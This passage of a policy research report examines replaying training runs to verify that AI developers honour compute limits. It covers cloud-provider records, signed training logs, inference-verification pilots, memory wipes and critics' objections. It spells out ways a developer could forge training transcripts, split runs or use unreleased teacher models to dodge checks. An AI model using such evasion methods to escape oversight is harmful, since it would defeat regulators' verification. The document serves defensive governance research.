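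The regulator can rent the type of chip that the developer used, or have the developer's own cluster re-run a segment while officials watch. Using matching chips and software avoids much of the trouble with rounding, and re-running on the developer's cluster keeps the weights in the building. Unlike rival states, a regulator can also put some trust in signed statements from the chips, if it has no reason to think that the manufacturer would help the developer cheat.

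Replaying even 2% of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would keep 1,000 H100s busy for 58 days at 40% utilisation. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, the replay would cost about $2.8 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the largest penalty under the Illinois law as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. A regulator would be unlikely to spend $2.8 million on routine checks, though a law could make the developer pay.

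Regulators will also have more runs to check. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The staff who could check them are scarce and expensive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a plan in which CAISI would evaluate every frontier model before release, but developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. Such a rule would constrain developers only if CAISI had the staff and tools to finish on time, and a two-month replay would be hard to fit within such a deadline.

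Retained data look like the easiest gap to close. At Open-1B's ten bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a model with 400 billion weights takes 4 terabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints would take 4 petabytes. Storing them would cost around €70,000 at the hard-drive prices that Cankaya and colleagues used for their gateway, which is trivial next to the cost of the run. A legislature could therefore require developers to keep checkpoints, and to hand over their hashes, well before any agency could replay a frontier run. Such a rule might suit only today's training methods. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues generally for mandated transparency over prescriptive rules, because the technology changes faster than such rules can. The law could partly address this objection by requiring developers to keep whatever a re-run would need, without listing the files.

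### What cloud providers can check

Many developers rent their chips, so a third party already has records of the work. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examine what these providers could verify for a regulator without looking at a customer's code or data:

| What the provider would check | Can it do so without seeing code or data? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Probably, with a rigorous process | Identity documents, payments, company ownership |
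| Whether the work is large-scale training or answering users | Probably | Number of chips, how busy they are, traffic between them |
| How much computing the customer used | Yes, as an estimate | Chips rented, hours, sometimes readings from the chips |
| Which data or code went into a model | No | The provider would have to see them, or use trusted execution |

Billing records are the hardest of these for a customer to falsify, because the provider creates them. A customer can disguise the power and traffic patterns, though this would probably slow the workload. In earlier research that Heim and colleagues cite, classifiers distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy, but the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves. Even a 5% error rate may be too high for deciding whether to report a customer to a regulator.

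One proposal is for customers to declare what a large job is for, and for the provider to compare the declaration with its own readings and follow up on doubtful cases. A customer who claims to have trained several small models instead of one large one would have to show that they did. Replay could serve as the follow-up, since it tests what the provider can't see.

A customer could also split a training run between providers so that no single provider sees a total above the limit. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that providers report how fast a customer is computing as well as how much computing it has used. They estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Using the chip's usual peak speed in the calculation gives 38,000 at the same utilisation, but few customers rent even that many.

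The approach is weakest where the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners, as is common in frontier AI. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to internal use too, but a company can't be relied on to report its own violations. California considered a narrower duty in 2024. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's summary, SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to identify their customers and be able to shut down the training of advanced models. The governor vetoed it.

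### Signed records of a training job

A provider could go further and issue a signed record of each job. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that does this. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings. The platform trains the model in a locked-down container, hashes the inputs and outputs, notes the software and hardware, and signs the record. Anyone with the platform's public key can later check that a dataset or model is the one in the record.

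The test machine had a single Nvidia RTX 3060, a consumer graphics chip. Training jobs took between 13 and 231 seconds, and making the record took 0.35–0.39 seconds regardless of job length. This added 3% to the time for the shortest jobs and 0.2% for the longest.

We can conclude little from these results about a frontier run, which would involve thousands of chips and hashing far more data. A bigger obstacle is that the platform bars custom code, because a developer who could run any program on it could falsify the record. It supports only classification and regression in TensorFlow, a standard machine-learning library. Frontier developers write their own training software and would be unlikely to accept this restriction. The platform also doesn't check the content of the data, so a poisoned dataset in a valid format would get a valid signature.

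Everyone has to trust whoever runs the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back it, which might be acceptable within one country. Replay would be a useful check on the platform. The record already specifies the data, the settings and the final model, but it doesn't list intermediate checkpoints, so an auditor would have to repeat the whole training job.

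### Auditors and resident evaluators

Document audits are cheaper than replay, and governments have already started to require outside auditors. Illinois will require annual independent audits of developers' compliance from 2028. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor can read a run's configuration, estimate its compute by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens, and compare the estimate with the invoices. This catches carelessness and crude lies, but a developer that forges its logs consistently could still pass.

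Evaluators who work inside a company, as the SAFE draft proposes for government staff, would see more than an auditor who reads documents. With enough access, they could notice an undeclared run, which replay can't do. They might see it in the cluster's job schedule or hear about it from employees. But they would see only what the law or the company allowed them to, and they couldn't tell from a log whether it describes the computation that took place. If they collected hashes of the checkpoints during a run, they could replay a few segments later if something looked wrong. For a national regulator, this seems a better use of replay than routine sampling.

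### A run just under the limit

Suppose California's Attorney General asks a developer why it hasn't followed SB 53, and the developer replies that training its largest model took 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 4% below the law's threshold of 10²⁶. The model has 400 billion weights and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, which comes to that total at six operations per weight per token. The developer rented 30,000 H100s for 90 days.

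The cloud provider can confirm the chips and the dates, but not whether the run stayed under the limit. At full speed, those chips could have done 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, so the developer's figure implies a utilisation of 41%. At 43%, the run would have crossed the limit, and nobody can estimate utilisation that closely from an invoice.

A verified transcript would do better, because the size of the model and the number of tokens in each step then give the total by arithmetic. Say the developer really used 44 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and removed 4 trillion from the record. There are three obvious ways to do this:

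- If it left some tokens out of every batch, every segment would be false, and a single replay should expose it.
- If it cut out one continuous stretch, only the segment across the gap would be false. Random replays would probably miss it, so the Attorney General should first look for an abrupt jump in the weights.
- If it left out the end of the run, every declared segment would pass. The released model would then differ from the last declared checkpoint, which a comparison of hashes would show without any replay.

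Even if the whole transcript is true, it may be unclear whether the run exceeds SB 53's limit. The law's definition doesn't specify whether to count operations that the chips repeat only to save memory. At the ratio in the earlier 256-chip run, counting them would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, well over the limit. The definition includes computing for reinforcement learning, but doesn't specify whether this covers the attempts that the model generates as well as the updates to its weights. Nor does it mention the computing that another model used to write synthetic training data. Replay could help measure all three, though the third only if the developer had kept the records, but a legislature or a court would have to decide which to count.

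The Attorney General would also still not know whether the developer had trained a larger model elsewhere. The provider's records, a subpoena and staff testimony would be more useful than replay for finding that out. In the EU, none of this would affect whether the threshold is met, because the declared run is already nearly ten times the size at which the Act presumes a systemic risk.

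## What has been built, and what do research agendas ask for?

Nobody has publicly demonstrated replay of a large training run under inspection conditions, where the Prover controls its own data centre and the Verifier re-runs segments of its choice on a trusted cluster. Researchers have replayed training only in their own tests, on models of up to 2 billion weights when they trained all the weights, and up to 14 billion when they trained only a small add-on. Several groups are now building the equipment that inspections would need, but most of their pilots check inference.

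A first demonstration on a small model wouldn't need much computing. Training Open-1B took about 32,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $65,000 at the previous section's assumed $2 an hour. Replaying 2% of the training would add $1,300. The taps, the guarded cluster and a team of skilled forgers would probably cost far more than the chip time.

### Pilots that re-run inference

Amodo Design is a hardware engineering firm that works on verification. Its post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, published after July 2026, describes a pilot the firm is building on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips but gives no results. Network taps record the traffic, and a separate computer re-runs some of the work and compares the answers.

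The comparison uses a published method called *DiFR*. A language model picks each token partly at random, so the checker re-runs a logged request with the same random seed and sees whether the same tokens come out. Rounding causes a few differences even when the provider is honest, but changing the model causes more. In tests, 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly whether a provider had compressed the weights to 4 bits each. A second version compares compact summaries of the model's internal values and detected a wrong configuration from as few as two tokens.

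A lazy provider would compress a model to save money. A state that wants to hide training would probably leave the declared answers unchanged, so these results provide little evidence of how well the pilot would work against such a state.

Cankaya has gone further and removed the rounding differences. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers describes *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, which won the best paper award at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of the seemingly random variation in a model's answers comes from how the developer set up its hardware and software. If the Prover records those details, an auditor can reproduce the answers exactly, even on different hardware. Cankaya's software for imitating another chip's order of additions, described earlier, has handled a model with 4 billion weights.

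The result fits Cankaya's earlier experiments. In *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI*, he ran inference in dozens of set-ups, and in nearly all of them repeated runs gave bit-identical results when the settings stayed the same. Changing the set-up changed the results in a consistent way. An auditor could therefore use the last few bits to check whether the Prover used the hardware and software it declared.

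The start-up Lucid Computing is running a test that may become the most informative one. It has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, and a government-funded red team (people paid to attack a system to find its weaknesses) is trying to defeat the equipment. According to Amodo Design, the red team has authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including negative ones. Most of the evidence in this field comes from researchers attacking their own inventions, so an independent team with that much freedom would be an improvement.

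### Recording traffic and wiping memory

A pilot also needs components that can keep up with a real data centre. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested whether an ordinary server with a 32-core processor could hash everything on a link of 400 gigabits per second. The server kept up when the traffic came in packets of 1,500 bytes or more, sizes Amodo considers realistic. With packets of 512 bytes or less, it fell behind and lost some. A specialised Nvidia network processor did worse, reaching about 162 gigabits per second.

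Amodo generated the test traffic itself, but a hostile Prover might send tiny packets to overload the recorder. The Verifier would have to limit how many small packets the Prover may send, or treat any gap in the record as a failure. The newest links run at 1,600 gigabits per second, four times the speed Amodo tested, and Amodo says hardware that can hash at that speed is still scarce. Its solution would also use a server for every link.

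Replay can't detect undeclared work on known chips, but wiping memory can disrupt it. A hidden training run has to keep its weights from one hour to the next. If the Prover must regularly overwrite all of a rack's memory and then reload only declared files, the hidden run loses its progress.

The hard part is proving that the Prover overwrote everything. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a method in which the Verifier sends a short random seed, and the Prover's machine uses it to calculate enough numbers to fill its memory. Each number depends on earlier ones. The Verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply. A Prover that kept a hidden file would have discarded some numbers to make room and would have to recalculate them if asked for them. Amodo measured that the main processor could do about 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, so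 it arranged the numbers to make recalculating one take at least 65,536 hashes.

This protection makes wiping slow, because most of the numbers it calculates don't end up in memory. Filling 130 GiB directly would take about 2,000 hashes for each number stored, or 61 hours in total. Amodo made this much faster by dividing the memory into small pieces that many threads could fill at once.

In a first test, the wiping method cleared nearly all of the 2 GB of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, along with an attached disk. Based on timings from H200 hardware, wiping one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system would take an estimated 43 minutes, excluding the disks. Disks were much slower. A 1 TB disk advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160 and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill, so a GB200 system with 15 TB of storage could take over 24 hours.

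Amodo has not reported wiping a rack. Some readers have taken the test to show that wiping one took 24 hours and left over 100 TB unwiped, but both figures can only be estimates. Amodo says the part nobody can wipe should be under 1 GiB, though it still has to find a way to fit the chips' drivers into that space.

The difference between the two times matters because the Verifier would want frequent wipes. A daily wipe would take up 3% of a rack's time if it lasted 43 minutes, and all of it if it lasted 24 hours. Amodo plans to look at filling several disks in parallel, wiping only part of a system at a time, and data-centre designs that keep storage separate from the trays. Amodo also has to cover the memory in network switches, and to wipe everything simultaneously so that the Prover can't move a file between devices. It has already corrected its first published times, which didn't account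 for part of a security requirement.

### Running code that both sides have inspected

A trusted cluster must run a test on one side's secrets without revealing them to the other. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried this with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic. In the trial, described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in for its own, and AISI supplied a set of biology questions. The model answered the questions inside the protected part of an Nvidia H100 in a commercial cloud.

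Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, uses this to argue that verification without disclosure is already possible, since both sides could inspect the code before it ran on their private data. He thinks the approach could work at scale today for commercial models. But he wouldn't rely on it to protect state secrets, because these chips weren't designed to withstand an attack by a great power.

The test was small and involved no replay. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a later pilot that used real secrets, testing a Google model on unpublished questions from Singapore's AI safety institute and MLCommons, an industry group. Both pilots tested finished models. Replaying a training segment would also require putting the optimiser's state and the training data into the protected environment, and for a large model that environment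 would have to span many chips.

| Project | What it has run or is building | Hardware | Attempts to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of training | Segments of small runs | Up to 48 H100s for Open-1B; mostly a few chips | False records that the researchers made themselves |
| Amodo's pilot | Taps and re-run inference | One rack of H200s | None reported |
| Cankaya's exact replay | Inference with a 4-billion-weight model | Several kinds of chip | None reported |
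| Lucid's test bed | Monitoring equipment on servers | Racks of H100s | A government-funded red team |
| Amodo's traffic hashing | Generated traffic at 400 gigabits per second | One server | None reported |
| Amodo's memory wipes | Wipe of nearly all the memory in a small computer; timings on larger hardware | Raspberry Pi, H200 hardware and a 1 TB disk | None reported |
| OpenMined's first pilot | Private test of an open-source model | H100 in a cloud | None reported |

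### What has to come first

Baker and colleagues list the open problems by layer of verification. The table rearranges the ones that matter for replay by what each depends on:

| Problem | What it needs first | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with few false alarms | Complete records of settings, software and hardware | Exact for some small runs |
| Tests for spoofed transcripts | Reliable replay, and a varied set of forgeries to test against | Rules of thumb, and one theorem that needs a trusted witness |
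| Workload modelling: the best utilisation a job could reach, and the power it would use | Verified descriptions of the declared work | Small power experiments |
| Trusted clusters | Tamper-proof enclosures, and limits on what can leak out | Designs, and enclave pilots for testing models |
| Pilot of the whole system | Rough versions of everything above | Amodo's pilot, for inference only |
| Red teaming of the whole system | A working pilot | Not yet possible for training |
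| Manufacture and installation | A design that has survived red teaming | Waiting for the rest |

Researchers can work on spoofing, workload modelling and trusted clusters at the same time, but the later steps have to wait. Baker and colleagues recommend building pilots first, then bringing in world-class attackers, and manufacturing last. The attackers might be recruited through intelligence agencies or an international contest run by NIST, the American standards institute. They chose this order because the organisations that can do the last two steps have little time. Having cheaper attackers try each part earlier, as Lucid does, would be sensible, since a new kind of forgery discovered at the end could force everyone to return to the work in the second row.

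Pilots should also run long enough to produce some failures that don't involve cheating. Cankaya wants both sides to learn which faults cause false alarms, and to agree on how to investigate mismatches, before anyone relies on the system.

In May 2026 the non-profits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together over 100 researchers and engineers in San Francisco to discuss these problems. One question in the programme of FAR.AI's *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) is how partial re-execution can give strong guarantees when results vary and the Prover is trying to cheat. Others are how to detect unreported training, and which benchmarks and red-teaming methods would show whether a system is secure.

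Another of its questions is how to account for the computing behind synthetic data, reward models (which score answers during reinforcement learning) and distillation (training one model on another's answers). These complicate replay because one model's transcript may depend on several other models, each of which would need its own record.

Workshop participants also spent considerable time on an easier problem, proving which model is answering a request. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this as feasible with current methods and commercially useful, since developers also want to know whether someone has tampered with a deployed model. It lists evidence about training as a topic for future research. In a comment on his system overview, Cankaya likewise suggests starting with inference verification and relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready. He points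 to notes on verification algorithms that Amodo published in June 2026 as recent work on both.

Starting with inference makes commercial sense, and it would test the taps, commitments and trusted clusters that training replay also needs. But an inference pilot would not cover checkpoints, gradients or forged training histories, so even a successful one would address almost nothing in the second row of the table.

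### Money and deadlines

Baker and colleagues found that most of the problems on their list were getting little or no work in early 2025, because few security researchers study scenarios in which a state makes its chip and cloud companies collude.

Baker and colleagues report only small sums of funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on FlexHEG, the tamper-proof chip enclosure described earlier. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy announced another $2 million to $10 million for mechanisms built into hardware, some of them unrelated to verification. Even at the top of that range, the total of about $14 million would pay for replaying 2% of each of only five 10²⁶ FLOP runs, at the earlier estimate of $2.8 million per run.

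More funding has followed. The organisers of the San Francisco workshop offered quick research grants, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, offered $10,000 for each winning proposal. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving set up an incubator for new organisations and also supported OpenMined's later pilot. NIST is working with OpenMined on confidential testing of AI models and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

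Estimates of the time needed vary with what people hope to build. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that replay would take one to five years of research, or until 2029 at the latest. Harack expects a robust verification system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. Cankaya's design target is a system that governments could install within weeks or months, using parts that factories already make, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. The installation time doesn't include the research and red teaming that would have to come first.

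### The statement of 28 July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest public request for this kind of research, came from staff at AI companies. It asks the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast automated AI development advances. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

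The statement's signatories want governments involved because competition puts each company and country under pressure not to slow down alone. They want the option of slowing AI development if AI begins to automate AI research, but they don't ask anyone to slow down now. The statement doesn't mention verification or replay, and it names no budget, agency or deadline.

Experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that could confirm a slowdown is happening and hold every company to the same rules. This interpretation is reasonable, since a company that slows down needs to know that its rivals have done the same, but the signatories have not endorsed any particular verification method.

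OpenAI and Anthropic later backed the statement as companies, according to Notebookcheck. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. The companies could begin by saving replayable records of their training runs and letting an outside team try to forge one.

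Amodo and Lucid responded to the statement by asking companies and governments which claims they most want to verify, because some tools can verify only one kind of claim. Their examples of claims are that certain chips do only inference, that a company is using a model that has passed agreed tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. Replaying training would be most useful for verifying the third. If governments decide they need only the first two, there will be much less reason to fund replay.

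## How feasible do critics think replay-based verification is?

Most of the published doubts about replay come from people who want verification to work and list replay's problems hoping someone will solve them. Critics outside the field tend to object to broader policies, such as governing AI through computing power or making any deal with China, and improving replay wouldn't resolve those objections.

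### A cluster that both rivals trust

Replay needs a computer that gives the Verifier results it can trust without revealing the Prover's secrets. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order" and list it among the projects that have to start early. They add that physical inspections can often make up for missing technology.

Cankaya gives the best reply. In the design described earlier, each side brings its own cluster and the verdict leaves the room only if the clusters agree, so neither side has to trust the other's chips. But the Verifier's machines would still handle the Prover's weights and data, and Cankaya accepts that a leak of even a few bits could matter. He proposes keeping the audit room small, possibly only three racks, and guarding it with extreme care.

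A room that small is better suited to checking a model's answers than to checking large training runs. Suppose each party has one rack with the computing power of 100 H100s, running at 40% of peak speed. Replaying 2% of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 19 months, and replaying just one of 1,000 segments would take a month. A bigger room would be faster but harder to guard. In theory, then, Cankaya has a solution for inference and small training runs, but not yet for the largest ones.

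### How ready is the technology?

Baker and colleagues expect that states will probably be able to get around both the chip-based checks and the external devices, including replay, until research makes substantial progress. Drawing on the literature and 18 interviews with experts, they could still outline a plausible way to deal with every problem they identified. These outlines have yet to be developed, and a Verifier can't rely on replay without tests for spoofed transcripts, which remain on their list of open problems.

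Samar Ansari rated 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the April 2026 survey mentioned earlier. The ratings follow technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale that engineers use to describe how close an invention is to everyday use:

| Rating | Criterion | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable (levels 7–9) | Working prototypes or production systems exist | Cloud providers' records, on-site inspections, coarse power monitoring |
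| Near-term (4–6) | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Chip registers, software that checks a chip's location |
| Requires R&D (2–3) | Technically plausible, but no working prototypes | Proof-of-training, including Shavit's replay; attestation of AI workloads; FLOP counters inside chips |
| Speculative (1) | A concept with no clear route to building it | Training that starts only when several parties sign cryptographically |

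Ansari also judged proof-of-training a strong fit for a multilateral treaty, but applicable to national regulation only with caveats. The other advanced tools follow much the same pattern, so a treaty would depend most on the least mature mechanisms. Ansari advises governments to fund the research first, because laws that assume it has already succeeded would be unenforceable.

The rating for replay is a little harsh. It rests on one author's reading of the literature, which for proof-of-training is mainly the papers by Jia and colleagues and by Shavit. Liu and Sharma, among others, have since built software that replays real training, so working prototypes exist for trainers who cooperate. The rating "requires R&D" still seems right for a state that controls its own data centre and wants to cheat.

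Ansari also warns that verification may arrive too late. Mechanisms built into chips might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Governments can insist on them only while a few companies dominate advanced chipmaking, and Ansari thinks that leverage could fade by about 2032 in a bad case or 2036 in a good one. This argument is weaker against replay than against new chips, because inspectors can add taps and audit clusters to existing data centres.

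Amodo Design expects verification to improve step by step, with intelligence work, whistleblowers and audits alongside it. If governments can sign an agreement first and strengthen the checks later, this is a fair answer to the objection that verification methods are immature. But Peigné and colleagues think the technical means of verification must exist before negotiations begin.

### The burden of exact replay

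A commenter on Cankaya's draft argued on the forum LessWrong that exact replay demands much more than the draft implies, because every piece of software in a run, including closed code from suppliers, has to behave identically each time, and any update can break this. The commenter added that this would burden honest developers as well as cheats, so both would want to move their work to unmonitored chips.

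Cankaya replied that inference normally already gives identical results if the set-up stays the same. The commenter conceded this but maintained that training is harder. The evidence on training is mixed. In small-scale tests, Peigné and colleagues found that deterministic settings caused only a modest slowdown. But the largest runs also split each layer across several chips, which must constantly combine partial results. For this traffic, they report that deterministic settings reduce bandwidth by 64–89%. They propose special software to avoid the loss, but haven't yet shown that it works.

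A checker can start replaying from any saved checkpoint, so the commenter was mistaken in thinking that training rules out spot checks that take little compute because each step depends on the one before. Overall, replay looks like a serious engineering burden, but a developer could probably manage it by planning for it from the start. The incentive to move work off monitored chips is harder to remove, particularly if developers can choose which chips to enrol.

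### Training without a fixed dataset

Researchers designed replay for a single long run on data that the developer fixed in advance. But in much of today's training, models learn from their own attempts at tasks and from text that other models wrote, and developers keep updating them after release.

With reinforcement learning, a Prover can't commit in advance to data that don't exist yet, as described earlier. This is a harder problem than storage. To re-run one of the model's attempts, the Verifier needs the weights that produced it, and these change throughout the run. For a model with 400 billion weights, saving the weights after each of 1,000 updates would take about 800 terabytes, which would cost around €14,000 at the hard-drive prices used earlier.

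A developer can use synthetic data to benefit from a forbidden model while declaring only a permitted one. Ansari cites an example from Pistillo and Villalobos in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model above the legal limit, never releases it, and uses its synthetic data to train a smaller model below the limit. A replay of the smaller model's training would pass because the transcript is true. The Verifier would also need the record of the teacher's training to catch the violation.

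Continual updates mostly increase the number of runs. Fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the computing used in the original training, and Pistillo and Villalobos consider it too widespread for regulators to track. Replaying one such update would take little computing, but someone has to decide which updates to check and when a much-altered model counts as a new one.

These difficulties support Cankaya's view that verification should start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until training checks are ready. But an audit of a finished model can't show how much computing or which data went into it, and could easily miss a backdoor. The commenter who raised the burden of exact replay also thought these audits would give the most ambiguous results.

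It makes sense to build verification for inference first, but until training can also be verified, an agreement would have to either ban most training or set conditions on it that can't be checked. *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation and not a forecast, includes a temporary ban. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, countries would declare their computing infrastructure and pause all new training runs, probably with checks that their chips were doing only inference.

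### Progress that needs no large run

Even perfect replay would be of limited use if dangerous models no longer needed large training runs. Hooker, whom Ansari quotes, calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expects fixed thresholds to fail. Mueller argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. Ansari regards this as the strongest sceptical position and accepts that distributed training could, within a decade, make large runs hard to detect.

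If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today could be trained within the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in a little over three years. A Verifier could replay that training without finding any violation.

The research behind such savings is even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Barnett's finding that about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP in total. MIRI's draft would require a report only at ten times that amount, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small.

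The first of two decent replies is that small experiments are often a poor guide to larger runs. Practitioners report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefits of several of the most important innovations depend on scale. Researchers who want to advance the state of the art therefore need larger runs, which are easier to detect.

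The other reply is that an agreement can restrict the research itself. Scher lists 28 ways to support such restrictions, including resident auditors, rewards for whistleblowers, and code reviews that look for new training methods. Replay could back up the code reviews, as it could under MIRI's draft treaty. Scher also guesses that outlawing the research would cut effort on it to 1–10% of the previous level, but calls this figure speculative.

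These replies narrow the objection without removing it. It applies to any agreement that only limits computing, with or without replay.

### The case for blunt limits

Governments wouldn't need to check how anyone trained a model if they could make large-scale training impossible. They could track chips, cap the size of runs and slow the connections between machines, as some of the proposals described earlier would. Scher and Thiergart expected limits on connection speed to be ready sooner than replay.

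*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (2026) casts doubt on how well the quick version would work. Its author concludes that current prototypes for restricting chips to inference would probably do little to slow training, mainly because so much of reinforcement learning consists of inference. Stricter measures could probably buy at least a year if governments introduced them early enough. The author names three, any one of which would probably be enough with today's algorithms:

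- accounting for more than 95% of the chips' computation or memory;
- wiping memory every few minutes;
- re-running outputs so precisely that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry hidden data.

The post originally left open whether anyone could put these measures in place at short notice. In a later edit, the author was more optimistic and expected some prototypes within months. Frequent wiping looks the furthest off, given Amodo's estimate that wiping a single tray takes 43 minutes. The third measure is a kind of replay, applied to a model's answers. Blunt limits can therefore need much of the same equipment as training replay, even if no training is replayed.

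They also can't distinguish acceptable training from unacceptable training. Cankaya expects totals, such as the FLOP in a run or the share of chips doing training, not to be enough to stop covert development. They would also be little help with more detailed rules, such as one requiring an AI system to reason in a form that its supervisors can read. Another commenter on his draft would still start with coarse checks, using readings that cloud providers already collect. A reading that suggested training would be enough to send inspectors, even if it wasn't proof.

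A government that wants a rapid halt would still do better to start with blunt limits than to wait for replay.

### Objections to any agreement

Many political objections would apply to an agreement that never used replay. Replay makes some of them worse:

| Objection | Without replay | What replay adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lost business and research | Slower training, stored records and audit clusters |
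| Secrecy | Inspectors see buildings and chips | Real weights, code and data enter an audit room |
| False alarms | Suspicious buildings or power readings | Mismatches from faulty chips or missing settings |
| Concentration of power | Someone sets the limits and may control access to chips | Someone also decides which mismatches count as violations |
| Foreign inspectors | They count chips and watch buildings | They also help guard and run the audit room |

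Replay is most useful for preserving secrecy during verification. An article in Lawfare argues that the United States and China could use privacy-preserving computation to check each other's compliance without revealing secrets. This works in principle, since the Verifier only needs to learn whether the check passed or failed. But it depends on an audit room that doesn't leak, and governments have little reason to trust one until skilled attackers have tried to break its security.

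Commenters warned Cankaya that a cheat could hide among false alarms until inspectors got used to dismissing anomalies. He had raised a similar problem himself, citing the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of acting on ambiguous evidence. The commenters were mainly worried about AI agents judging whether a piece of work was allowed. Exact replay should be less vulnerable, because inspectors can repeat it and check neighbouring segments. They would still need an agreed procedure for deciding who is at fault, which Cankaya's draft doesn't include.

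Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could hinder innovation and centralise information and power. They would limit it to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement. Ansari adds that corrupt governments could misuse chip registers and that some countries fear American dominance. These worries apply more to remote off-switches than to replay, which doesn't let anyone disable a chip.

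The debate over *AI 2040* is about the agreement itself, so progress on replay wouldn't settle it. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan would fail to achieve its authors' goals and would destroy things the critic values. In a comment on the LessWrong copy, a defender of the plan replied that the potential for surveillance would be even worse under most alternatives, partly because the public would see less of how companies train AI and how governments regulate it.

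Whether rivals would admit inspectors is the hardest question to answer from published research. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that American and Chinese lawmakers seemed to be backing off from stricter rules for fear of falling behind. They quote a statement from the Chinese debate that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". But they point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to fairly quick international cooperation, even between rivals.

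China might also get something in return. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how other countries used exported chips, it could replace some of its broad export bans with narrower rules. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, argues that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can verify it, so better technology might make governments more willing to negotiate. These are mostly Western researchers' views of what rivals might accept, so they are weak evidence of what Beijing would agree to.
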